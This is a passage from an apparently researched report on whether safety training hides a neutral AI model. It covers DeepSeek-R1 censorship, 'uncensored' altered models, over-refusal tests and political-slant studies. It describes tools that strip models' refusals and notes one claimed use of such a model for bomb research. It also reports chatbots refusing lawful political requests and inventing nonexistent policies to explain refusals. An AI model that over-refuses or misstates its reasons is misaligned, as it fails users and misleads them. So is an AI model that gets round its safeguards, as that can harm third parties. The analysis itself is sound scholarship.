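Pretraining data can produce something that looks like a safety layer. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) cites research in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when people asked in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese. The likely reason is that censors had already removed those topics from much of the Simplified Chinese text used for training. A user who noticed this might blame the company's safety staff and ask for the base model, but the base model would have the same gap.

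A base model is not reliably honest. It learns to continue text, much of which is fiction, advertising or error. It will probably continue a landlords' newsletter about rent caps as a landlord would, and a tenants' leaflet as a tenant would. Neither continuation is the model's true opinion. Post-training can make a model less honest, for example by rewarding flattery, but it can also reward accurate answers directly. Pretraining rewards them only when the next words in the text happen to be accurate.

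### Whether safety training is a separate layer

Lin denies that post-training adds a separate layer, because it changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills. Post-training also produces much of what people like about chatbots, including their tendency to answer questions. If the tenant could remove all of the post-training, the model might follow his question about rent caps with four more questions about housing policy instead of an answer.

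External filters are separate from the model, as Lin concedes, and DeepSeek's app has a conspicuous one. Fortune (2025) reported that when a user asked about the significance of Tiananmen Square, the app began typing an account of the massacre, then deleted it and offered to talk about something else. The deleted text came from the finished DeepSeek-R1, after all its post-training, so it showed nothing about a neutral base model, though seeing it disappear could understandably persuade people that a franker model lies beneath a layer of censorship.

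Filters can explain most of what a user sees, and for QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the idea of a separate layer is roughly right. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that a downloaded copy of the model clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 politically sensitive questions about China. The same model was much stricter on its official website. The researchers could not see what caused the difference, but it must lie mainly in what the website adds to the model.

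Noels and colleagues tried to determine whether refusals by 14 models came from external filters or from training. Of 156,486 responses to requests in six languages for information about political figures, 3.3% were refusals. They attributed error messages and repeated stock replies to external filters, and refusals in varied wording to training. Only DeepSeek's model and Gemini returned errors, and only two Russian models and, rarely, one Chinese model gave stock replies. Every model produced refusals in varied wording, so training probably accounts for some refusals in every model. Some of these may have been harmless, because claims not to know the person also counted as refusals.

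Gemini refused considerably more often with its default filters on than with most of them off. But the researchers list a different version of Gemini for each condition, so the filters may not explain the whole gap.

### What happened to altered versions of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is a better test of the neutral-core view than QwQ, because its restrictions remain when people download the model and run it without the company's filters. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 questions that R1 restricted and that three models from OpenAI and Meta had not flagged as harmful. Only 2.7% of R1's restricted responses were refusals, so a user who counted refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. The rest were template-like answers praising China.

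R1's restrictions depended on the language and type of request as well as the topic. When the researchers translated the questions, R1 restricted almost all of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. It showed no sign of censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects. So training had restricted its answers to direct questions but left it able to handle the material.

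In another experiment, Naseh and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's restricted answers about Taiwan. The model then gave restricted answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores were largely unaffected. The restrictions also spread to other Chinese political topics absent from the training data, and the model more often answered ordinary science questions without writing out its reasoning first. The neutral-core view seems plausible partly because a little training can add a strong restriction while hardly changing test scores, and people find the side effects only if they check for them.

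Altered versions of R1 provide the best evidence for the view. The AI search company Perplexity released one called R1 1776, which it describes as "unbiased" and as good as the original at mathematics and reasoning. Naseh and colleagues found that it answered all 10,030 of their questions without any of the censorship patterns they had identified. This would not have been possible if the restrictions had been inseparable from R1's abilities.

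R1 1776's answers were not always more accurate, though. The researchers also obtained full answers from the original R1, without retraining it, and had two AI judges compare them with R1 1776's answers to 600 of the questions. One judge found the original more accurate in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. When asked about the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin, R1 1776 described him as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. According to one judge, both claims were false. The percentages are rough, because AI judges make mistakes and both came from the same company, but they are evidence that altering the model changed more than its willingness to answer.

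Users may still have been better off with R1 1776 than with the original. By default, R1 would have answered most of these questions with praise for China, and an account of Qin's life with two errors may well be more informative than that. On these topics, R1 1776 can therefore be more accurate than R1's usual answers but less accurate than the answers R1 was capable of giving. The neutral-core view cannot explain why R1 1776 would fall short of what R1 could do, because it assumes that removing a restriction only uncovers what was already there. Perplexity made R1 1776 through further post-training, so its answers reflect Perplexity's choices as well as DeepSeek's.

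Models called "uncensored" usually have only some of their restrictions removed. Multiverse Computing (2025), a company that sells altered models, called its work on R1 "restoration" and said it had left core safety filters in place. Its *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) announced altered versions of two more Chinese models that also keep their restrictions on harmful content. In the company's own tests, the altered GLM 5.1 scored within one to three points of the original on most benchmarks. It scored higher on one coding benchmark (30.2 against 25.6) and lower on a test of work in a computer terminal (38 against 42).

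The company judged its "restoration" against models that it considers "uncensored by default", such as Meta's Llama 3.3, which has had post-training of its own, including safety training. The word "restoration" suggests instead a return to an earlier, uncensored state. Naseh and colleagues similarly used an OpenAI model as a relatively unbiased reference on China. Both comparisons are reasonable ways to detect one government's censorship, but they measure how far a model is from other companies' finished products, not from a neutral core.

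Lin concludes that R1's censorship is "neither a thin detachable mask on a neutral core nor an immutable essence". The evidence supports both halves. It also suggests that whether the rest of the model seems intact after the censorship is removed depends on what people test, since mathematics scores can hold steady while answers about history get worse.

### Models induced to claim consciousness

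People who believe in a suppressed self might find support in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked three small chat models to rate how far they and various other things have minds. They repeated the questions after reducing the effect of the models' safety training, and again after pushing the models' internal activity towards claims of consciousness. They compared most of the ratings with those of 500 Americans who had answered the same questions in 2023.

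| What the models rated, from 0 to 10 | Ordinary models | Safety training's effect reduced | Pushed to claim consciousness | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | Not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology, such as cars and televisions | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Natural things, such as mountains and the ocean | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
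| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | Not asked |

The models pushed to claim consciousness rated televisions and mountains about as highly as themselves, and far higher than people did. If a 7 were good evidence that a model had a hidden mind, it would be nearly as good evidence that a television had one. The ratings in the top row look like a self emerging as the safety training recedes, but a simpler explanation is that the researchers strengthened a general tendency to attribute minds to things.

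The averages also hide large differences between the models. When the researchers reduced the effect of safety training, Gemma-2-2B's rating of its own consciousness rose from 1.88 to 7.56, while the larger Gemma-2-9B's rose only from 0.00 to 0.15. Llama-3-8B's rating rose from 5.34 to 6.29, and a starting rating that high hardly suggests suppression. If safety training normally silenced a hidden self, the results should not vary so much between models.

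Kim and colleagues did not give the questionnaire to base models. They used a chat model with reduced safety training as a stand-in for one that had never had any, but the two may differ because the altered model still has the rest of its post-training. A base model may not have a consistent answer about whether it is conscious, since it could produce a claim of consciousness when continuing an interview with a poet and a denial when continuing an appliance manual.

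The researchers measured the angle between two internal patterns in the base and chat versions of Llama, one for refusing harmful requests and one for saying that non-human things have minds. An angle of 90 degrees would mean that the patterns were unrelated, and a wider angle would mean that they opposed each other. The angle was 100 degrees in the base model and 110 degrees in the chat model. Post-training had strengthened an existing opposition, which is closer to Lin's account of changed weights than to the idea of an added layer.

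The study does show that safety training can affect opinions nobody meant to change. The ordinary models attributed less mind to animals than people do. Reducing the effect of safety training brought their ratings closer to human ones and made them more likely to express belief in God and in supernatural things such as ghosts. Their scores for general knowledge and for reasoning about other people's thoughts did not change significantly. As with R1, the alteration changed some of the models' answers but preserved their measured abilities.

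The altered models' answers also moved closer to Americans' answers on 95 survey questions about subjects such as religion, values and happiness. This does not make the models a better authority on whether there is life after death. Kim and colleagues set aside whether any model is conscious. They also say they have not established whether claims of consciousness caused the other changes, or whether something else in safety training caused both.

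### Autonomy and free expression

People can want unfiltered models without believing any of this. Readers buy partisan newspapers knowing they are partisan, and the tenant may want a chatbot that takes a side on rent caps even if he knows its position came from training. To justify this, he only has to argue that he is an adult and the choice should be his.

Noels and colleagues base their argument on free expression but reject the idea of a neutral model. They ask who decides what counts as harmful and with what legitimacy, and warn that filters can make legitimate but controversial opinions less visible. They think that earlier studies' evidence of ideological and cultural bias, and differences in censorship between regions, should challenge the popular perception of chatbots as neutral. They want a range of models with different outlooks, and more openness about what each one restricts.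 *Seatbelts and straitjackets*, a commentary on DeepSeek, accepts that guardrails can protect people by withholding a recipe for mustard gas, but objects to a state or company using them to withhold factual history. This objection concerns who controls the restriction and why, so it applies equally to a filter and to a change in the model's weights.

The main objection to these arguments is that a model's answers can harm people other than the adult who asks. An adult's right to take risks does not obviously include a right to get help poisoning someone else, and a company may also have to consider children who use its product. How much a model adds to the danger is partly a factual question, but it has little to do with whether the base model is neutral. Even a perfectly neutral model could explain how to make mustard gas, and its developers would have the same reason to make it refuse.

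People easily confuse the argument that users should be free to choose their model with the argument that an unfiltered model is neutral. The user communities and governments that call for unfiltered or neutral models can confuse them too. A company that responds to a demand for autonomy by pointing out that its base model is biased has not addressed the demand. But free choice depends on knowing what is on offer, and a user who picks an altered model because its maker calls it "unbiased" has chosen it for a quality it may not have.

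## Demands for unfiltered and politically neutral models

People who ask for an unfiltered model want different things. Some want blunter answers, some want a companion or fictional character without limits on romance, and some want help with a lawful request that a chatbot has refused. Others mainly object to the politics of the answers they get. These demands can come from a folk theory, such as the belief that safety training covers up a neutral model, but they can also come from a bad experience with a product, without any folk theory.

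### Complaints on r/ChatGPT

The longest record of these complaints comes from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum that opened the day after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users from December 2022 to November 2025. The researchers used software to sort the posts into 128 topics, removed the topics that were too general or irrelevant, and then used a language model to identify which of the remaining 86 topics each post fitted.

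| Topic | Share of posts in January 2023 | Share in November 2025 | Trend over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship or content policy | 5.9% | 5.4% | Not significant |
| Complaints about getting direct or unfiltered answers | 1.7% | 2.8% | Not significant |
| Perceived bias in ChatGPT's answers | 1.6% | 0.5% | Fell, but not significantly once the researchers allowed for the number of topics |
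| Getting round restrictions | 3.8% (March 2023) | 0.4% | Fell |
| How language models represent knowledge | 3.3% | 1.3% | Fell |

The share of posts asking for direct or unfiltered answers rose by about two thirds between the two months in the table. But the trend line for the whole period rose by only a fifth, which is too little to rule out chance. At the forum's average of 125 posts a day, 2.8% is three or four posts. The topic also combines two complaints, since someone tired of long, hedged answers may not object to safety rules.

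The figures measure what people thought worth posting, not how annoyed they were. People can stop posting about a complaint because it has become familiar, even if it still annoys them. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and better educated than the general public.

Over the three years, discussion of how language models represent knowledge fell by more than half, while posts about censorship fell much less. People therefore don't seem to need much curiosity about how a model works to complain about its restrictions. They may still have had theories about how it works but stopped discussing them.

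The forum's biggest outburst came in the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, when 27.2% of posts complained about the new version, the removal of its predecessor GPT-4o, or lost conversations. Dai and colleagues found that at least 30.5% of those complaints involved emotional engagement with the chatbot.

### The Keep4o protests

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, restored it within days after an outcry, and retired it from the product in February 2026. Users who wanted to keep it protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. They asked for a particular model, not an unrestricted one, but many also objected to safety measures. Two researchers have classified the reasons they gave.

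*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, all from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This implies a theory that a chatbot's character comes from its underlying model, which is largely correct. Much of Rui's manner came from GPT-4o's weights, so a different model given the same saved notes would have produced a different Rui.

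Lai also tested whether losing a choice turned private disappointment into a protest about rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Of the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", 51.6% did. Expressions of grief and attachment were not significantly more common in posts about lost choice. The link is partly due to overlapping vocabulary, because writing that a company forced something on you is already close to complaining about your rights.

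The larger study is Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, which covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, classify them. It found an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it in 22,879 posts, and could assign up to two reasons to each:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
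|---|---|
| Trust and continuity in the relationship | 37% |
| The style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public values and ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared history of work | 11% |
| Other | 2% |

The classification had no category for beliefs about training. Few posts were classified as "other", so such beliefs were probably not a common reason by themselves, but a post claiming that OpenAI had buried the real GPT-4o under safety rules could have been counted under quality or rights. Wu has not finished checking the classification. In a trial on 200 posts, agreement between a human coder and the majority of five language models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the six main reasons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average account posted almost ten times, so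 the percentages describe posts, not people.

Of the posts that demanded something specific, 21% opposed interventions in the model's behaviour, including its safety mechanisms. The most common reasons in these posts were that no other model was equivalent (39%) and that the replies had a particular style or quality (30%), while only 15% appealed to users' rights. People who objected to the safety measures mostly complained that the product had got worse.

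Users who demanded an unfiltered GPT-4o were right on one point, that something could come between them and the model. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. This routing was separate from GPT-4o's weights, so OpenAI could have turned it off without retraining anything. Users would then have had GPT-4o with all its post-training, though, not a neutral model. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

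### Companion and role-play users

People with AI companions have dealt with changes like these for longer. In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi (2026) collected 3,292 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 in which people described their own romantic relationships with AI. Of these, 25.7% were mainly about a platform's rules, filters and policies, while 31% concerned technical problems and 20% risky or unwanted behaviour by the chatbot. Nearly all the posts came from forums about Replika and Character.AI.

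Many of these users could not work out what the rules were. One asked whether the company had strengthened the filter that month, because the chatbot now blocked things it had allowed the month before. Others attributed shorter replies or a colder manner to censorship or to an update, and some felt the change had damaged the relationship or the companion's personality. A few implied that human moderators were influencing the replies in real time, and a few of Searchlight's respondents likewise thought that a person writes the answers. Users who guess wrong may demand the removal of a filter when the companion changed because the company trained a new model.

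Users of AI companions don't all want fewer limits. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) read 2,078 Reddit posts by users of Character.AI, where people create characters for others to chat with. Some were annoyed or upset when a character turned an ordinary story sexual without being asked, and one found the result distressing enough to post it with a content warning. Complaints that the characters were too restrained were far more common. The company had tightened restrictions over several years, presumably because so many users were minors, and in October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s altogether.

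Some complaints were about how badly the filter worked. It could stop a reply halfway through a sentence, and one user pointed out that characters still said degrading things about people's gender or disability. Someone who objects to both wants a more accurate filter, and a model with no restrictions would make the second problem worse. Kieserman and colleagues suggest letting users hide characters meant for intimacy, or labelling them with tags and warnings as fan-fiction sites do.

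These users also had theories about training. One guessed that the unwanted content came from a genre of fan fiction in the training data, which is plausible. Others were fairly sure that characters learned from other users' chats, and one was trying to improve the characters' behaviour by teaching the model how real relationships work. People who believe that characters learn from chats may blame other users for a character's behaviour and want the company to restrict them, but the company's choice of training text could just as well be the cause.

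### Control and free expression

People who make unrestricted models tend to justify them with arguments about power. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing models' refusals, told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power for good. Neither argument requires the underlying model to be neutral.

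Weidmann also calls AI an information processing and retrieval system "akin to a search engine", which is close to the lookup view. This comparison makes a refusal look like hiding an existing page, which is easier to call censorship. But the argument about free expression doesn't depend on the comparison, because people would also object to a word processor that refused to type certain opinions.

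The supply of unrestricted models has grown quickly. By May 2026 the model-hosting site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. New tools had made altering models far easier, so the increase isn't a direct measure of demand. People run these models on their own computers, so nobody can count how often they are used. WYSU mentions their use in cybersecurity research, police simulations of terrorist attacks, and pornography, as well as a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used such a model to research a bombing.

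### How many of the reasons depend on a folk theory

None of these studies measured how many people wanted fewer restrictions because of what they believed about training. We can still ask which of their reasons would remain if they learned how training works.

| Reason | Example | Would it survive an accurate account of training? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about training | Moderators are steering the replies, or a safety layer hides the companion's real self | Often not |
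| Attachment | A user has lost a companion that only GPT-4o could produce | Yes |
| Lost usefulness | The replacement writes worse, or the filter spoils a story | Yes, though the user may have blamed the wrong cause |
| Autonomy | Paying customers should be able to choose their model | Yes |
| Free expression | A few companies should not decide what everyone can write | Yes |

By this test, only one of the five depends on a folk theory, but folk theories can strengthen the others. A user who thinks GPT-4o had feelings has an extra reason to object to its retirement, and 12% of the Keep4o posts that made a specific demand raised the rights and welfare of people or of AI. Someone who thinks a refusal hides a finished answer will feel more strongly that a company is interfering with what they read. The evidence can't show how often this happens, because researchers have classified what people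 demanded and why but haven't asked the same people how they think models work.

### Tests of how often chatbots refuse

Some of the complaints about refusals were well founded. *That Violates My Policies* (2025) reports the third round of tests by The Future of Free Speech, a research group that works with Vanderbilt University. In the first round, in February 2024, the group tested six leading chatbots and found that most refused more than 40% of its prompts, according to an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Chatbots were also often willing to write for one side of an argument but not the other.

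The prompts asked for speech that was controversial and possibly hurtful but legal. In Big Think, the group gives as examples a Facebook post for or against transgender people's participation in women's sports and an argument that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. The researchers chose these requests because they were likely to cause trouble, so a 40% refusal rate doesn't show how often ordinary users met refusals. But it does suggest that users who complained about being unable to get one side of a live political argument were probably describing the product accurately.

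Some models had become more willing to answer by April 2025. For its report that October, The Future of Free Speech ran more than 500 prompts on models from eight companies and concluded that outright refusals had become rare overall. In the part of the test on contentious social and political issues, the model from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, answered everything, while Alibaba's refused systematically. The decline in refusals is real but hard to measure precisely, because both the prompts and the models had changed since 2024.

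Subtler restrictions remained that users could reasonably resent and that a count of refusals would miss. When asked to argue for one position, models sometimes added arguments against it. Most models were also more likely to give an argument in the abstract than to write it as a social media post.

The decline in refusals shows that companies could choose how much their models refused, as many of the people who complained had said. But the companies released new models with different post-training rather than removing a filter from the old ones, so the decline is not evidence that there was a neutral model underneath.

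The Future of Free Speech argues that the companies' design choices must be decisive because their training data is unlikely to differ much. This is also a theory of training, and it is difficult to check because, as the report itself found, none of the companies it examined disclosed their datasets. The argument may explain why one company's model refuses a prompt that another's answers, but it cannot explain a political leaning that all the models share, which could come from the data they have in common.

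*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its content decisions, found that models still sometimes refuse to write political criticism. The Board is concerned that models may carry the restrictions of repressive governments into countries where such criticism is legal. It could not determine the cause, but according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, it suggested that models had absorbed biases from their training data or that companies had weighed their legal risks.

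The Oversight Board also warns users not to rely on a model's own explanation of why it refused. Models often give these explanations confidently, but they may be wrong. Some folk theories about refusals probably come from the chatbots themselves. For example, a chatbot may cite a policy against criticising a head of state when it has no such policy, and a user who believes it will be more convinced that somebody wrote a rule.

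### Perceived political slant

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured how politically slanted chatbots seem to the public. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). They used ratings because earlier researchers had mostly given models political quizzes, which are not much like the questions people really ask.

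For 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. This agreement is the study's most useful result because it is hard to dismiss as one party's grievance. Raters perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, which they could not on average distinguish from neutral. They rated the models from xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers, as the second most left-leaning.

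One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba said it should be abolished, because abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters saw this as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides and said there was no consensus. People found the neutral answers less biased and of higher quality, trusted them more, and were more willing to consider using the model.

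Hall acknowledges that these are perceptions, and that people may see a correct statement as slanted or a false one as neutral. Hall adds that treating every question as balanced can favour the status quo, and that companies may have to decide which facts and principles they will not be neutral about.

The results also show a conflict between the popular demands for unfiltered and neutral models. The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful", which irritate people who want a direct answer. A chatbot cannot give a blunt verdict on the death penalty and also refuse to take a side. Some models become neutral by not answering at all, but refusing to answer is also a form of filtering. In 2025, Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots on two political quizzes, and Google's Gemini declined every question, however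 often it was repeated.

### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". It doesn't regulate what companies offer the public, though a company that sells to both the government and the public may prefer to maintain a single version. The order defines ideological bias broadly, and Brookings notes that the order's examples include the concepts of unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

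The order's wording makes the most sense if bias is something developers put into a model. Its title refers to preventing bias, and its text tells developers not to build partisan judgements into a model's answers on purpose, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. On this theory, a developer who adds no ideology gets a neutral product. This theory combines the programmed-rules view with the first premise of the neutral-core view.

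The theory is partly right. Developers do decide which answers to reward, and a company's attempt to correct one bias can create another, as happened when Google's image generator drew racially diverse Nazis. But Ceron and colleagues found that pretraining data also has a political slant, so a model could fail a test of neutrality even if its developer added nothing. To make it pass, the developer would have to intervene more, by choosing what to reward on each disputed subject, and someone would have to decide which answers were neutral.

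The order can be defended without any theory of training. A government is entitled to specify what it buys, and it could want chatbots to avoid expressing opinions for the same reason it expects civil servants to. Such a specification applies to the model's answers, regardless of what produced them, but it needs a test. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the government moved in December 2025 to require vendors to measure political bias, but Brookings was not aware of any measure shared across the industry.

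Politicians and business leaders also blame the data. Musk has attributed the left-wing bias of AI to "woke" training data, and some prominent Democrats have warned that models automate the prejudices in what people write. Though politically opposed, both complaints are versions of the mirror view, in which a model reproduces the faults of its data. Both are closer to the evidence than the order's wording, since they locate the problem in pretraining.

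Some political pressure on AI companies concerns particular answers. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes complaints that chatbots repeat too many negative facts about Trump, or place him last when asked to rank presidents by effectiveness. Two legal experts told Platformer that a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *NRA v. Vullo*, gives the companies a solid defence. The Court held in that case that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech.

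### What happened when xAI tried to correct Grok

If a model's politics came from written rules, its owner could correct them by writing better ones. Musk appeared to think Grok, xAI's chatbot, could be corrected this way in July 2025. When a user of X asked it to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low fertility rates instead.

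After the correction, Grok gave an answer Musk preferred, but this did not make Grok neutral, because naming low fertility as the greatest threat to civilization is also a political opinion. Brookings attributes the change to fine-tuning, but Musk made it overnight, so a new system prompt could explain it equally well.

Changing one answer was also easier than changing a general outlook. The New York Times asked the May and July versions of Grok a set of political questions and found that more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. In Brookings' tests, Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass, a 62-question quiz, but a shorter quiz from the Pew Research Center still classed it as an "establishment liberal". Such quizzes are crude measures, and the mixed result may be due as much to them as to Grok.

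Instructions can also lead to harmful output. In the same month, Grok's account on X praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI had recently instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated, and it removed that instruction after the posts appeared. xAI later apologized and blamed outdated instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people.

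None of these instructions mentioned Hitler, but a model responds to an instruction based on what it has learned to associate with that kind of language. In the writing that models learn from, people who say they are not afraid to be politically incorrect sometimes go on to make poorly substantiated claims. The instruction probably pushed Grok towards imitating such writers.

Westwood and colleagues got better results with neutral prompts, but their task was easier. They asked for balance on questions with two familiar sides, and the answers only had to seem fair to people. An instruction can change a model's behaviour a good deal, but only testing the answers can show whether it has made the model neutral.

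Brookings also tested two chatbots built for conservative users, and the results suggest that it is hard to get consistent answers by any method. Arya, from the social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost everything, which Brookings takes as a sign of successful fine-tuning. But when the researchers asked each question three times, Arya's answers differed 42.5% of the time, and it garbled some of the answer options. Truth Search, from Trump's company Truth Social, relies on the search product Perplexity and cited only a handful of conservative outlets, yet it scored as more liberal than conservative. If chatbots copied their answers from sources, as the lookup view holds, Truth Search should have given conservative answers. Many of the articles it cited had little to do with the question, so the opinions probably came from the underlying model.

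### A warning about training data

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested what happens when people hear that a chatbot's training was politically slanted. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view while staying truthful.

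The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. Another read that AI has biases in no particular political direction and that companies try to correct them. A third read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards sources favourable to the party they opposed. The fourth read the same warning plus material about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, including a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

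| Group | Average change in agreement with the mistaken belief (scale of 0 to 4) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | −1.20 | – |
| Warning about training data | −0.93 | 23% (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%) |
| Warning about training data and Altman | −0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

The 28% is the drop in persuasion, from 1.20 to 0.86, divided by the original 1.20. ChatGPT still changed people's minds after the stronger warning, but 22.1% of those who saw that warning abandoned their belief entirely, compared with 34.4% of those who saw a blank screen.

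The warning about data alone, without Altman's photograph, accounted for most of the effect. Both partisan warnings also reduced persuasion significantly more than the message about undirected bias did. People were evidently more troubled by the idea that training data favours their opponents than by the idea that it is biased.

Republicans and Democrats read warnings that made opposite claims about the same training data, so at least one claim was false. The warnings reduced persuasion in both parties, with no significant difference between them, so a claim about training can affect people whether or not it is accurate. This gives politicians an incentive to make such claims freely, and gives companies a commercial reason to appear neutral, beyond any government order.

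People who had read the stronger warning wrote and argued more during the conversation. Afterwards they were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (by 0.20 standard deviations) and slightly less trusting of chatbots in general (by 0.10). The researchers did not ask whether participants wanted ChatGPT retrained, freed of its restrictions or kept out of politics. The experiment therefore shows that a belief about training can change how people respond to a chatbot's arguments, but not that it leads them to demand a different model.

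## Public acceptance of refusals and safety rules

A man may tell a pollster that AI needs stricter rules, then be annoyed when a chatbot won't explain how to pick the lock on his own shed. These reactions can be consistent, because the pollster asked about rules for everyone and the chatbot refused a request he knew was innocent. Researchers have measured support for rules in general far more often than reactions to refusals.

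### Polls on AI regulation

In Searchlight's August 2025 survey, 67% of American adults worried more about too little regulation of AI than about too much, and 62% preferred progress with safety testing. Other pollsters have found similar majorities. For *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March. Of these, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". When the centre repeated the question in June and July for its topline report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% said "too little", which was not a significant change.

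Someone who says the government has done too little to regulate AI may be thinking of layoffs, and may have no opinion about what a chatbot should refuse to write. When Annenberg asked about particular areas of life, people most often expected AI to harm privacy, children's safety online and jobs.

Support also depends on whether the question mentions a drawback. Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 Americans in January and February 2026 about what they would give up for safer AI. According to Fathom's *AI Governance*, 86% considered trust and verification important "even if it slows innovation", and 87% said the same of accountability even if it created liability risks for companies. But people can rate any number of principles as important without giving anything up.

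Support for AI safety measures fell when people had to weigh trade-offs. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that 90% of respondents thought it important to verify that AI products for children are safe before anyone uses them. But Fathom found the public split when the alternative was a faster release with continued monitoring. 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) until its risks are clearer. Only 47% supported international cooperation, and this fell to 34% if the United States would have to give up control.

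Fathom has a stake in these results, though it takes no money from corporations. It wants independent experts to have a larger role in overseeing AI, and its press release, *New Poll*, linked the survey to state bills on independent verification of AI products. The finding that agreement breaks down over American control is less helpful to Fathom's case, so it is less likely to result from the survey's wording.

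Hearing the case against regulation doesn't necessarily change people's minds. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey, found that people were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but that majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals before Congress for regulating AI.

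### Rules about what AI may write

Polls on AI-generated speech relate more closely to refusals, because a company that forbids some kind of content has to make its chatbot decline requests for it. The sponsors tend to be free-speech groups. In January, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026) found that 92% of 1,000 Americans thought it at least somewhat important for governments to protect free speech when regulating AI. The question included no competing goal, and the 92% combines three of the five possible answers ("somewhat", "very" and "extremely" important). Only 60% chose "very" or "extremely".

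In the same poll, 72% were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI, and the same percentage were at least somewhat concerned about the government regulating human expression that uses AI. At least 44% must have been concerned about both, so campaigners for and against regulation could cite the answers of many of the same people.

FIRE got a much closer result in May 2025, when it named a competing goal. FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, an essay by the director of The Future of Free Speech, reports that 47% prioritized free speech in politics, even if that meant tolerating some deceptive content, while 41% prioritized protecting people from misinformation.

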